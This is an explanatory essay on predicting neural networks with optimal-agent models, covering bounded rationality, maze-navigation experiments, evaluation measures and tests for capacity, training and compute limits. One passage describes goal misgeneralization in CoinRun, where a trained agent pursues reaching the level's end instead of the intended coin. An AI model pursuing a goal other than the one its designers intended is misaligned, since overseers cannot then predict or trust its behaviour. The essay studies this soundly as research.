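# Where optimal-agent predictions of neural networks fail, and how to correct them

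## Predicting a trained network as if it were an optimal agent

A neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on examples or rewards, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. What it does depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, but a person can learn almost nothing about its next answer by reading several billion numbers. People who have to predict a network therefore often ignore its weights. They ask what goal the training served, work out what an agent pursuing that goal perfectly would do with the available information, and expect the network to do the same. This kind of prediction is called an optimal-agent model. It can be accurate with very little work, but it can also greatly overestimate how well the network will perform.

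A network processes its input in layers, each of which does arithmetic on the output of the one before. One run through all the layers is a forward pass. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each forward pass produces a probability for every possible next token. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Many models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. That text becomes part of the input to later forward passes, so writing it lets the model use more passes to work on the same question.

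Training changes a network's parameters in many small steps to lower one number, the training loss. In the first phase of training a language model, the loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 when p is 1/2 and 4.6 when p is 1/100. Later phases reward answers that people or automatic checks approve of. Networks that play games usually train on reward from the start, to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards.

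### Dennett's chess computer

The strategy is older than today's networks. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described three ways a person playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. He called them stances.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts a machine's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, they could trace the electrical input through every circuit to the printed move. Dennett thought this pointless for a working chess computer, but people do take the physical stance when something has gone wrong, such as when the machine doesn't respond because it is unplugged. Someone taking the design stance ignores the materials and relies on what the machine and its parts are for. An opponent with a copy of the program can predict the move by following the instructions by hand, and the prediction will be correct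 provided that every part works as designed.

Neither method worked for the best chess programs of 1971, which even their designers could not predict by reading the code. An opponent could still take the intentional stance, working out the most rational move given the rules and aim of the game and expecting the machine to play it. This treats the machine as having goals (checkmate, winning pieces) and beliefs (where the pieces stand). Dennett did not think one first had to settle whether a computer really believes anything, because the calculation comes out the same if one talks about its information store and goal specifications instead.

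Intentional prediction assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is optimal. Dennett called such predictions "very precarious". They depend on the goals, constraints and information that the predictor ascribes to the machine, and a mistake about any of these can change which move counts as best. The predictor must also find the best move, which a weak player facing a strong program may be unable to do. A malfunction upsets a prediction from the design stance, but a prediction from the intentional stance can fail even when every part works perfectly, because the design has a weakness that nobody can foresee from that stance. For example, a program that never looks more than three moves ahead will fall into a trap that closes on the fourth, and an opponent who considers only what the program's best move would be will not expect this.

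In a later restatement of his view, which the essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes at length, Dennett advises starting with the ideal of perfect rationality and revising it downward as circumstances require. People disagree about how far one can revise it before one is no longer taking the intentional stance.

The design stance toward a trained network has to cover what training made the parts do as well as what people built them for. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) identifies two versions of the stance that are mixed together in Dennett's writing. In one, the predictor ascribes functions to the parts, and in the other, the predictor also reconstructs what a designer intended. The two usually agree for a chess program but differ for a network, because engineers choose the training objective and nobody chooses what a particular layer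 does.

### Two forms of the optimal-agent model

To apply the intentional stance to a network one has to write down what "best" means. For a network that acts, it means the action with the highest expected return:

best action = the action *a* for which Σ P(*s* | *a*) · V(*s*) is largest,

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *s*, P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome after that action, and V(*s*) is its value.

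In a two-armed bandit problem, a gambler chooses between two slot machines. Machine A pays one coin with a known probability of 0.55. Machine B also pays one coin, but its probability is unknown and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5. With one pull left, the optimal agent chooses A. With two pulls left, choosing A twice yields an average of 1.10 coins. Starting with B yields an average of 0.5 on the first pull. If B pays, its estimated probability rises to two thirds and the agent stays with it; if not, the agent switches to A. The average total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.55, or about 1.108. The optimal-agent model therefore predicts B by a small margin, because the first pull also provides information for the second. A system that considered only the next pull would choose A.

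For a network that predicts, "best" means the Bayes-optimal prediction of the next item. The ideal predictor holds a set of hypotheses about where the data come from, weighs each by how well it fits the past, and averages their forecasts:

P(next | past) = Σ P(*h* | past) · P(next | *h*).

For a coin of unknown bias, and a particular starting assumption about which biases are likely, the sum simplifies to a counting rule. After *n* tosses with *c* heads, the probability that the next toss is heads is (*c* + ½)/(*n* + 1). *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) uses this rule as a building block. The rule gives 0.5 before any toss, 0.75 after a single head, and 0.7 after three heads in four tosses. Using the observed frequency as the prediction would instead give heads a probability of 1 after a single head, and the first tail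 would then incur an infinite loss.

### Why training gives some reason to expect the optimum

Dennett expected the intentional stance to work wherever there is reason to suppose a design is near optimal. His example was a distant planet with unfamiliar creatures. If natural selection has shaped them, they will respond suitably to at least the more common events in their surroundings, so a visitor can predict their behavior from their needs. Training a neural network is also a selection process, and its criterion is written down.

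For prediction the argument takes one line. Let ξ stand for the true probabilities of the source of the training data and ρ for the network's. The average loss of the network, minus the average loss of a predictor that knows the source, is

E[−log ρ] − E[−log ξ] = D(ξ‖ρ) ≥ 0.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between two sets of probabilities and is zero only when they agree. Any departure from the optimum therefore increases the expected loss. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a network that always answers 50% has an average loss per toss 0.082 above the minimum, and training can remove that excess. When the source first draws a hidden task, such as the bias of a coin, and then produces data from it, the predictor with the lowest expected loss is the Bayesian average given above. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019)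 sets out the theory for networks that act as well as for networks that predict. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment, presents the objective for language models in the same form, as a divergence between the distribution of the data and that of the model.

Genewein and colleagues name two conditions for a network to reach the minimum. Some setting of the parameters must produce the optimal behaviour (realizability), and training must find that setting (convergence). An argument about where the minimum lies does not show that a network meets these conditions.

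Small networks can meet both. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained networks with memory on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits for which they could compute the optimal behaviour exactly. Over episodes of 20 steps, the trained networks were virtually indistinguishable from the optimal agents. Genewein and colleagues made the prediction task harder by changing a coin's bias at moments the network could not observe. With the best of ten random starting points, nearly every type of network they tried still came close to the optimum.

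Language models allow a rougher check. The exact minimiser of the loss on the training corpus is known. After each context, it gives every token the frequency with which that token followed the context in the corpus. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compared this minimiser with the Pythia research models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on contexts chosen to cover a range of lengths and frequencies. The match was almost perfect on 20% of the contexts, and agreement generally rose with model size, but there was a long tail of misses. Many came from contexts that occur only once or twice in the corpus. There the minimiser puts all its probability on the few continuations that happened to follow, while the network spreads its probability more widely. This is a failure only if the training loss is the standard, since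 a model that had memorised every accident of its corpus would be of little use on new text. The misses on common contexts are harder to excuse, because the training data had shown the right proportions many times. Among contexts that occur at least 10,000 times, the fit grew worse the more evenly the real continuations were spread (a rank correlation of 0.81 in the largest model).

Researchers have tested the intentional stance more loosely on leading models, which are far larger than the Pythia models, by asking whether an ascribed belief predicts what a model will choose. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked a range of models 16 questions about each of hundreds of cases, such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease or whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the hidden werewolf. From some of a model's answers about a case, they inferred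 a single number for its degree of belief, then used that number to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly 80 to 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, which often changed their decision when the same choice was presented as a bet.

These figures measure coherence, which is weaker than optimality because a model can act consistently on a false belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) says that the intentional stance is often useful for language models, but that their beliefs depend on context far more than those of people or animals, partly because a model may treat the description of a situation as a cue to play a role.

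### Why the expectation holds only near the training conditions

The loss depends only on situations that occur in training. Two strategies that do equally well in those situations have the same loss, even if they behave differently elsewhere, so we can't use the argument from training to predict which one the network will learn.

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran skilfully to the end of the level and missed it. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" had earned identical rewards in training, so a prediction based on the coin seemed accurate until the coin moved. The prediction then failed because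 it assumed the wrong goal, not because the agent was too small or too slow. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same result and a fix, which was to train agents with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level. Those agents collected the coin wherever it was.

Milder changes harm the predictions less. Genewein and colleagues took networks trained on sequences of 256 tosses and ran them on sequences of up to 4,096. The predictions drifted away from the optimum but stayed reasonably good.

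### Overprediction and the three resource limits

Even with the right goal and familiar conditions, an optimal-agent model can predict better performance than the network delivers, an error called overprediction. In a shift cipher, for example, each letter stands for the letter a fixed number of places along in the alphabet, and an optimal agent that knows the rule decodes every message correctly. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words, and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

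McCoy and colleagues had predicted the direction of the gap. They reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word of internet text would favor likely words even in a task where likelihood should not matter. This better choice of goal let them predict which messages would be harder, but not how many GPT-4 would get wrong. Predicting that number requires knowing what the network lacks.

A trained network may lack capacity, training or run-time compute. Capacity is what a network of a given size and architecture could store or compute with the best possible parameters. Training is insufficient when good parameters exist but the process has not reached them, perhaps because there were too few examples. Run-time compute is the computation the network uses to produce one answer, including any chain of thought. Capacity and training correspond to what Genewein and colleagues call realizability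 and convergence. Run-time compute is a separate resource because it can vary from one question to the next while the parameters stay fixed.

An optimal agent can always give the ten-thousandth digit of π, because the digit follows logically from the definition of π. A network without a calculator may get it wrong. The statistician Leonard Savage used a similar case against the theory of rational choice. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality*, he pointed out that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. A network that gets the digit wrong may have too few parameters to store a long table of digits. It may have enough parameters, but have trained on text in which that digit hardly ever appeared. Or it may have learnt a sound procedure that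 takes thousands of steps, but have to answer in a single forward pass. The wrong digit alone doesn't reveal which of these is the cause, and a longer chain of thought would fix only the last.

The idea of building such limits into the theory comes from the study of people. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing the perfectly rational "economic man" with a chooser whose rationality fits the information and computing capacity that real organisms have. He later named the idea bounded rationality. He argued that a theory of choice should include some of the chooser's own limits alongside the constraints that the world imposes. For example, someone selling a house may settle on $15,000 as an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it, without working out the best price obtainable. Simon also estimated that eight moves by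 each side from a middle-game position in chess allow about 10²⁴ variations, but that he could choose a move after examining fewer than 100 by looking for a line that was clearly good enough. A bounded-rationality correction for a neural network keeps the goal of the optimal-agent model and adds an explicit limit on how well the network can pursue it. Researchers have since expressed this limit in several competing formulas.

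## Finding where the optimal-agent prediction fails

A network may match the optimal agent on easy cases and fall short on hard ones, so its average performance over all cases is a poor guide to how it will do on the next one. To find where the prediction starts to fail, one can fix a goal and the information the network has, compute what an optimal agent would do, make the task harder in steps, and record where the network's behaviour departs from the optimum.

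If a prompt asks a language model to reach the exit of a maze and doesn't mention speed, a detour is not an error. The reference has to be exactly optimal, or we might count a better move by the network as a mistake. It can use only what the network can see, since even an optimal agent has to explore hidden corridors. Difficulty should increase along one dimension at a time, or a fall in performance will have several possible causes.

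*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this procedure to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The researchers gave the model a text map with one symbol per cell and told it to reach a goal cell in as few steps as possible. At each turn it saw the whole current map and chose to move up, down, left or right. The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells a side, with six wall densities from 0 (an open grid) to 1 (a maze with no loops). The researchers generated ten random grids for each of the 30 combinations of size and density and ran the model ten times on each grid.

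The reference policy came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of partly explored paths and always extends the one with the lowest sum of steps taken and estimated steps remaining. The estimate was the Manhattan distance, the number of rows plus the number of columns between a cell and the goal. Walls can make the true distance longer but never shorter, so the first complete path A* selects is a shortest one.

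### Choosing a measure

The success rate is the simplest measure, but it depends heavily on the step limit the tester sets. Arghal and colleagues stopped each run after 1.5 times the length of the shortest path, which is 30 steps for a 20-step path. A network that steps backwards five times, and takes another step to return each time, arrives on step 30 and succeeds. With a sixth such error, it fails. The success rate therefore stays the same while errors accumulate and then drops suddenly.

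The share of optimal actions changes much less abruptly, from 83% to 80% in this example, so it is better for finding where the prediction starts to fail. But a network that moves back and forth between two cells scores 50% without making progress, because half its moves are optimal. The score also depends on chance, since random moves would score about 25% in a maze with a single route but close to 50% on an open grid, where two of the four directions usually lead closer to the goal.

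Neither measure takes account of how much a mistake costs. Lost return does:

lost return = V\*(*s*) − Q\*(*s*, *a*),

where V\*(*s*) is the return that an optimal agent would expect from situation *s*, and Q\*(*s*, *a*) is what it would expect if it had to take action *a* first and could then act optimally. Stepping away from the goal on an open grid costs two steps, while walking into a wall costs one. In the two-pull bandit problem described earlier, starting with machine A costs only 0.008 coins, yet the share of optimal actions would count that choice as a complete error. Arghal and colleagues do not report lost return, so their results show how often the model erred but not how expensive the errors were.

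One can also compare how often the network takes each action with how often the optimal policy does. Arghal and colleagues do this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the mean of the two distributions' Kullback–Leibler divergences from their average. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, when they have no action in common. This measure is the most informative for modeling the network's errors as random noise, because it uses the frequency of every action.

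Divergence from a reference policy also needs the most care when several actions are equally good. Suppose going up and going right both lie on shortest paths. The reference policy of Arghal and colleagues gives each a probability of one half. A network that always goes right never makes a mistake, but its divergence from this reference is 0.22. Even a network that chose between the two at random would score 0.22 in a cell it visited only once, since its observed frequencies would be 1 and 0.

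The share of optimal actions avoids the problem because it counts any of the best moves as correct. The divergence also avoids it if we measure the distance to the nearest optimal policy instead of the one that divides probability evenly among the best moves. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, that distance is −ln *q*, where *q* is the total probability the network gives to the best moves. The distance is zero for the network that always goes right.

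### What happened as the grids got harder

The model's moves were less often optimal on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Averaged over wall densities, the share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on 7-cell grids to 95.2% at 9 cells, 84.1% at 11, 79.4% at 13 and 78.7% at 15. Averaged over sizes, it fell from 100% on open grids to 84.4% at a density of 0.8 and 66.6% in the full mazes. The divergence from the optimal policy also rose with size and density. Ties can't explain the rise with density, because they are most common on open grids, where the divergence was lowest.

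The perfect score on open grids shows that the model could find itself and the goal even on the largest maps, and that it headed for the goal. But stepping towards the goal is always optimal on an open grid, so success there requires no search. The errors appeared once the model had to find a way around walls. The optimal-agent prediction is exact on open grids and fails steadily more as the required computation grows, as we would expect from a resource limit.

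Arghal and colleagues also rotated the grids by 90 degrees, reflected them, exchanged rows with columns, and swapped the start with the goal, none of which changes the length of the shortest path. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy or success rate (the smallest p-value was 0.18). This is also consistent with a resource limit, since the changed grids take the same amount of work to solve.

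However, this test can miss a directional bias because it compares average scores. If the random grids favour no direction, a network that is bad at moving left will do worse on some grids after a rotation and better on about as many others, so the average will hardly change. Detecting the bias would require comparing how much each grid's score changes, up or down, after a rotation with how much it changes when the same grid is rerun unrotated.

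In one variant, the model had to collect a key to get through a locked door. It succeeded every time, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which made the task easier. Accuracy dropped slightly, to 97.2%. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

Lack of ability is a poor explanation for these errors, because the model had just solved a harder version of the task. The wrong moves also tended towards one object, the key, whereas a network that has run out of capacity or computing time should go wrong in more varied ways. The effect was small, since fewer than 3% of moves were non-optimal, and some of those would have gone towards the key by chance. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learnt to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed,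 because it contained a long explanation of how keys and doors work, with emphasis on getting the key first, even on grids that had no door.

In a third variant, with two equally short routes and a key on one of them, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. It succeeded in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grid without a key, but with about a hundred runs of each, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. There is stronger evidence that the model prefers the route with the key. Because both routes are equally short, a predictor who counted only optimal moves would miss this preference.

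### Wrong goal, wrong beliefs or too little ability

A network may fail to choose the action with the largest Σ P(*s* | *a*) · V(*s*) for three reasons. It may pursue a different goal from the one the predictor assumed, so the predictor has the wrong V. It may have false beliefs about what its actions will do, so its P is wrong. Or it may have the right goal and the right beliefs but fail to work out which action is best. A single step towards the useless key could have any of these causes. The model may value keys, it may expect to meet a door, or it may have lost track of the route and fallen back on a habit.

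More observations of the same kind may not help locate the failure. Any sequence of moves is optimal for some goal, if only the goal of making exactly those moves, so a predictor who may revise the goal after every failure can fit any past behaviour without being able to predict what comes next. Changing one component while holding the others fixed is more useful. Moving the coin in CoinRun left the agent's skill intact and revealed its goal. Removing the door did something similar for the key. To test for false beliefs, one can state the relevant fact and see whether the behaviour changes. To test for ability, one can make the same problem smaller, or measure the component skills separately and predict from those.

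Arghal and colleagues looked for false beliefs inside GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict what each grid cell contained from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. The probe identified about 70% of cells correctly and usually placed the model and the goal within two steps of their real positions, but it recovered the walls less well. They then computed the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one, so the researchers conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

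That conclusion is plausible but uncertain, for two reasons. A mistaken map will make some wrong moves look right by accident. Also, at every grid size the model's moves fitted the real map at least slightly better than the decoded one (97.3% against 90.1% on the smallest grids), so the decoded map can't be exactly what the model was acting on.

Ability is just as hard to isolate in this experiment. The researchers restricted run-time compute from the start by running GPT-OSS-20B at its low reasoning setting, because otherwise it did not finish reasoning about large, dense grids even with 10,000 tokens. They also tried grids in which fog hid every cell until the model came near it. The model retraced its steps needlessly and walked towards dead ends it had already seen, and a high reasoning setting did not help. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, made the same mistakes. Arghal and colleagues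 suspect that training on mathematics and code had not prepared either model for exploring mazes, in which case the mistakes would come from a lack of relevant training rather than a lack of computing time.

### What behaviour alone can reveal

There is also a mathematical limit on what anyone can infer from an agent's behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study a case that favours the predictor. They assume the agent has an internal model of cause and effect and always chooses the best action according to that model. In the environment where it was observed, its beliefs about the results of every action are correct, and the predictor knows how often each action led to each outcome. They ask whether the predictor can then rule out any action in a new environment.

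One example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. In the original environment, 40% of patients have a certain blood-pressure reading. For them, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The hospital then starts giving every patient an additional drug that forces blood pressure to that reading. It seems obvious that the system will now prefer treatment 1.

The system may choose treatment 0. The other 60% of patients never had that reading in the original data, so the data don't show how they would respond to either treatment once they have it. The system might believe that treatment 1 would help none of them and treatment 0 would help all of them. The overall success rates would then be 0.4 for treatment 1 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 for treatment 0. These beliefs are consistent with all the data. Bellot and colleagues construct a complete causal model of this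 kind, and another in which treatment 1 is better.

When outcomes are simply good or bad and the agent has no other information about the case, their theorem gives this condition for ruling out an action *e* in favour of an action *d*:

P*d*(good, *z*) − [P*e*(good, *z*) + 1 − P*e*(*z*)] > 0.

Here *z* is the condition that the new environment imposes, and each probability was observed in the old environment under the action named beside it. The first term is the worst case for *d*, and the bracket is the best case for *e*. The medical figures give 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so treatment 0 stays possible. The converse also holds, so if no alternative *d* satisfies the theorem's condition, some model that fits all the data makes *e* the best choice.

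Whether the prediction is safe depends on how common the new condition was in the old data. If 90% of the original patients had had that reading, with the same success rates, the worst case for treatment 1 would be 0.9 and the best case for treatment 0 would be 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. The difference would be +0.35, so the predictor could rule out treatment 0. In this example, the prediction is safe when more than two thirds of the original patients had the reading.

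Bellot and colleagues then relax the assumption of perfect choice. An approximate maximiser may fail to notice small differences in value, so they require the left-hand side to exceed a margin λ instead of zero. With λ = 0.2 the predictor could still rule out treatment 0 in the 90% case, but with λ = 0.4 they could not. This is a very simple bounded-rationality correction, and the more error the predictor allows for, the fewer actions they can exclude. The predictor also has to fix λ before seeing the result, since a large enough λ is compatible with any choice.

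The bounds also loosen under the other two readings of a failure. In the original example, with 40% of patients, the two differences, one for each treatment one might try to exclude, are −0.4 and −0.8. If the system's beliefs may deviate from the observed frequencies by up to 0.1, the differences become −0.55 and −0.88. If the system pursues a substitute for health that is present in at least 90% of healthy patients, they become −0.64 and −0.82. If nobody knows how the substitute relates to health, both fall to −1, so the data exclude nothing. The same happens when the agent learns that part of its environment has changed but not how it changed.

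These results concern predictions about untested conditions, and more varied testing improves those predictions. Bellot and colleagues prove that observing the agent in several environments gives tighter bounds than observing it in one. This is a reason for someone raising difficulty in steps to keep testing up to the level where the prediction has to hold, instead of extrapolating from easier levels.

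### Why one try per task is not enough

A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one try and fail it on the next. So far we have ignored this and treated each task as something a network either can or can't do. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many papers report only the single-try success rate, too often from one run.

*k* tries can be scored in two opposite ways. The measure pass@*k* is the chance that at least one try succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them do. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced the second for work where an agent has to be right every time. For a single task with success probability *p* and independent tries, they are

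pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^*k* = *p*^*k*.

A network that succeeds on 30% of attempts has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts (pass@4) but a less than 1% chance of succeeding in all four (pass^4), so the choice of measure alone can make it look capable or incapable.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that an average pass rate does not show how the probabilities vary between tasks, so the average of *p* over a set of tasks doesn't determine either measure. Suppose one network succeeds 90% of the time on every task, and another always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and never on the tenth. Both average 90% on a single try, but the first succeeds on four tries in a row only 66% of the time, while the second still averages 90%. One could hope to locate the boundary between the tasks where the second network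 succeeds and those where it fails, but the first has no such boundary because it fails occasionally on every task.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied the stricter standard to 18 current models, using 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers every variant correctly on all four tries, 16 correct answers in total (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and reached 100% when one success in four tries was enough, but they averaged 85.8% under the strict rule.

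An optimal agent would score 100% on all three measures, so the size of the overprediction depends on the measure. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models, the overprediction is 2.2 points on a single try and 7.6 points under the strict rule. The weakest model scores 18.6% under the strict rule, an overprediction of more than 80 points.

Astra's two scores also imply that its errors cluster in a minority of families, where it fails repeatedly though not always. If it had a 97.8% chance of answering each question correctly and every try were independent, it would get all 16 answers right in only 70% of families, but it did so in 92.4%. A predictor who knew which families caused the errors could expect optimal answers almost everywhere else.

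Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail at everyday questions. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8% on these questions on a single attempt, which is lower than the best models.

However, mistakes of visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects, made up 73% of the wrong answers, while only 58% of the questions (316 of 544) included an image, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). Kelly and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer helped far less with these mistakes than with errors on text and symbols, so too little run-time compute probably doesn't explain most of them.

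## Identifying whether capacity, training or computing time is short

If a network still falls short when the predictor has the right goal and the network has the right beliefs, it lacks capacity, training or computing time. Training a larger network on the same data tests whether capacity is short. Training a network of the same size on more data, or on the same data in a different order, tests whether training is short. Letting the same trained network reason for longer before it answers tests whether computing time is short. This last test usually takes the least compute because it needs no new training, so it makes sense to start there.

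If adding capacity, training or computing time improves the network's performance, and nothing else changes, a shortage of that resource was limiting the network. A lack of improvement is weaker evidence that the resource was sufficient, because another shortage may have kept the network from using the extra resource.

### Enlarging the network

The capacity test is easy to misread because larger models also learn more from the same data. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a very large model needed almost 100 times less data to reach a given loss than the smallest model that could reach it. So when a large network succeeds and a small one fails after the same training, the small one may have had enough capacity for the solution but too few examples to find it. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger models have the same advantage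 when trained on rewards. Among models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters given the same number of distinct mathematics problems, the larger ones consistently learnt more, though the benefit of extra size began to shrink after 32 billion.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) distinguishes a shortage of capacity from a shortage of training by the loss the small network would reach if it were trained indefinitely. Suppose that after equal training the large network has a loss of 2.0 and the small one 2.3. If the small network's loss would eventually fall to 1.9, it is short of training and can catch up with more data. If its loss would level off at 2.1, it is short of capacity, and no amount of data will close the gap. In practice, one has to extrapolate this final loss from the small network's loss curve, so the diagnosis depends on the accuracy of the extrapolation.

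The test can also miss a real capacity limit, or suggest one where the shortage is mostly of data. A common formula for the final loss of a language model, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Researchers fit the other constants to many small training runs. If the second term is 0.05 and the third is 0.25, even an infinitely large network would lower the loss by only 0.05.

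Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that the large language models of the time were in roughly this position. They trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, with the same amount of compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but on four times as much data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. When Gopher failed at something Chinchilla could do, the reason can't have been that Gopher had too few parameters.

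Because the formula adds the two errors, it implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount at every network size. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) argues instead that a very small network can't use the extra data, and proposes a formula in which the scarcer resource is the bottleneck. If that is right, increasing network size and data together may help far more than either change alone would suggest, so it is safer to train four networks (small and large, each with less and more data) than to change one thing at a time.

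Enlarging a network also increases its run-time compute, because each forward pass involves more arithmetic. Extra layers add serial steps, while extra width adds work done in parallel. Widening the layers while keeping their number fixed therefore tests storage without adding serial steps.

### Changing the training

More training can mean new examples or more passes over old ones, and these are not equivalent. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes how researchers adjust the scaling law for repetition by replacing the token count with an "effective" amount of data, which grows less with each pass and never exceeds a ceiling. A network that has stopped improving on old examples may therefore still be short of new ones.

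Changing the order of the data gives clearer evidence when it improves the network. The network is the same size and has seen the same examples, so better parameters were available and the earlier training missed them. If the new order doesn't help, another order still might.

*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) shows that a training problem can easily be mistaken for a capacity limit. The researchers looked for the smallest network that could memorise a set of random facts, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). When they trained on random batches of facts, an unlucky batch could make the loss jump, and the network then needed many more batches to recover. This made the smallest successful network look larger than it had to be. Training on every fact at every step solved the problem.

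The training settings mattered even more. Basareh and colleagues first tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, as earlier studies had done. The number of parameters needed grew roughly as the number of facts to the power 1.5, so ten times as many facts needed about 30 times as many parameters. When they also tuned several other settings, including how the learning rate fell over time, the number of parameters needed grew much more slowly than the number of facts. (Both parameter counts exclude the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token.) Anyone who had stopped after the first round would have blamed the architecture, but the cause was mostly poor tuning.

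### Allowing more reasoning

A longer chain of thought may improve answers for reasons other than the extra serial steps. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that tokens with no content can increase what a network can compute, because they give each layer more positions to process in parallel. Replacing the reasoning with the same number of meaningless tokens tests for this. If the improvement remains, it came from the extra parallel computation. If it disappears, the content of the reasoning probably mattered, although a network that was never trained on such filler may be unable to use it.

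The same caution applies when longer reasoning doesn't help, as with GPT-OSS-20B in the foggy mazes, because training may not have taught the network how to use the extra time.

Researchers who can train their own networks can also pass the input through the same layers several times, and this looping adds serial steps without adding parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) compared ordinary networks with networks that ran through their layers four times, at sizes from 1 to 40 million parameters. Both kinds stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, but the looped ones did better on a task that required manipulating knowledge. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), networks with six layers, each used four times, almost matched networks with 24 separate layers on reasoning problems but were worse at memorisation. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*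 (2026) likewise found that looping improved performance on mathematics and did little for common-sense questions that depend on stored knowledge, though it leaves open whether this holds for models with billions of parameters.

If looping the network's layers fixes a failure, the network probably had too few computing steps, whereas if only adding parameters fixes it, the network probably had too little storage. There are theoretical limits on what both steps and storage can provide.

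### How much a network can store

Measuring how much a network can store requires data that it can learn only by memorising. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models on sequences of 64 random tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. If a trained model gives the right tokens high probability, the sequence can be encoded in fewer bits, and the number of bits saved is the amount the model has memorised. As the number of sequences increased, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

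This figure is a lower bound on capacity, because training may not have found the best way to use the parameters. In one run by Morris and colleagues, on a dataset of 8 million sequences, a model had stored only about 55% of its usual total when training stopped. It had seen each sequence about 256 times, and they expected it to store more with further training.

Other measurements of capacity differ. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured 2 bits per parameter on invented biographies when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. According to Basareh and colleagues, the same research found only 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a version of the Morris method to random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter.

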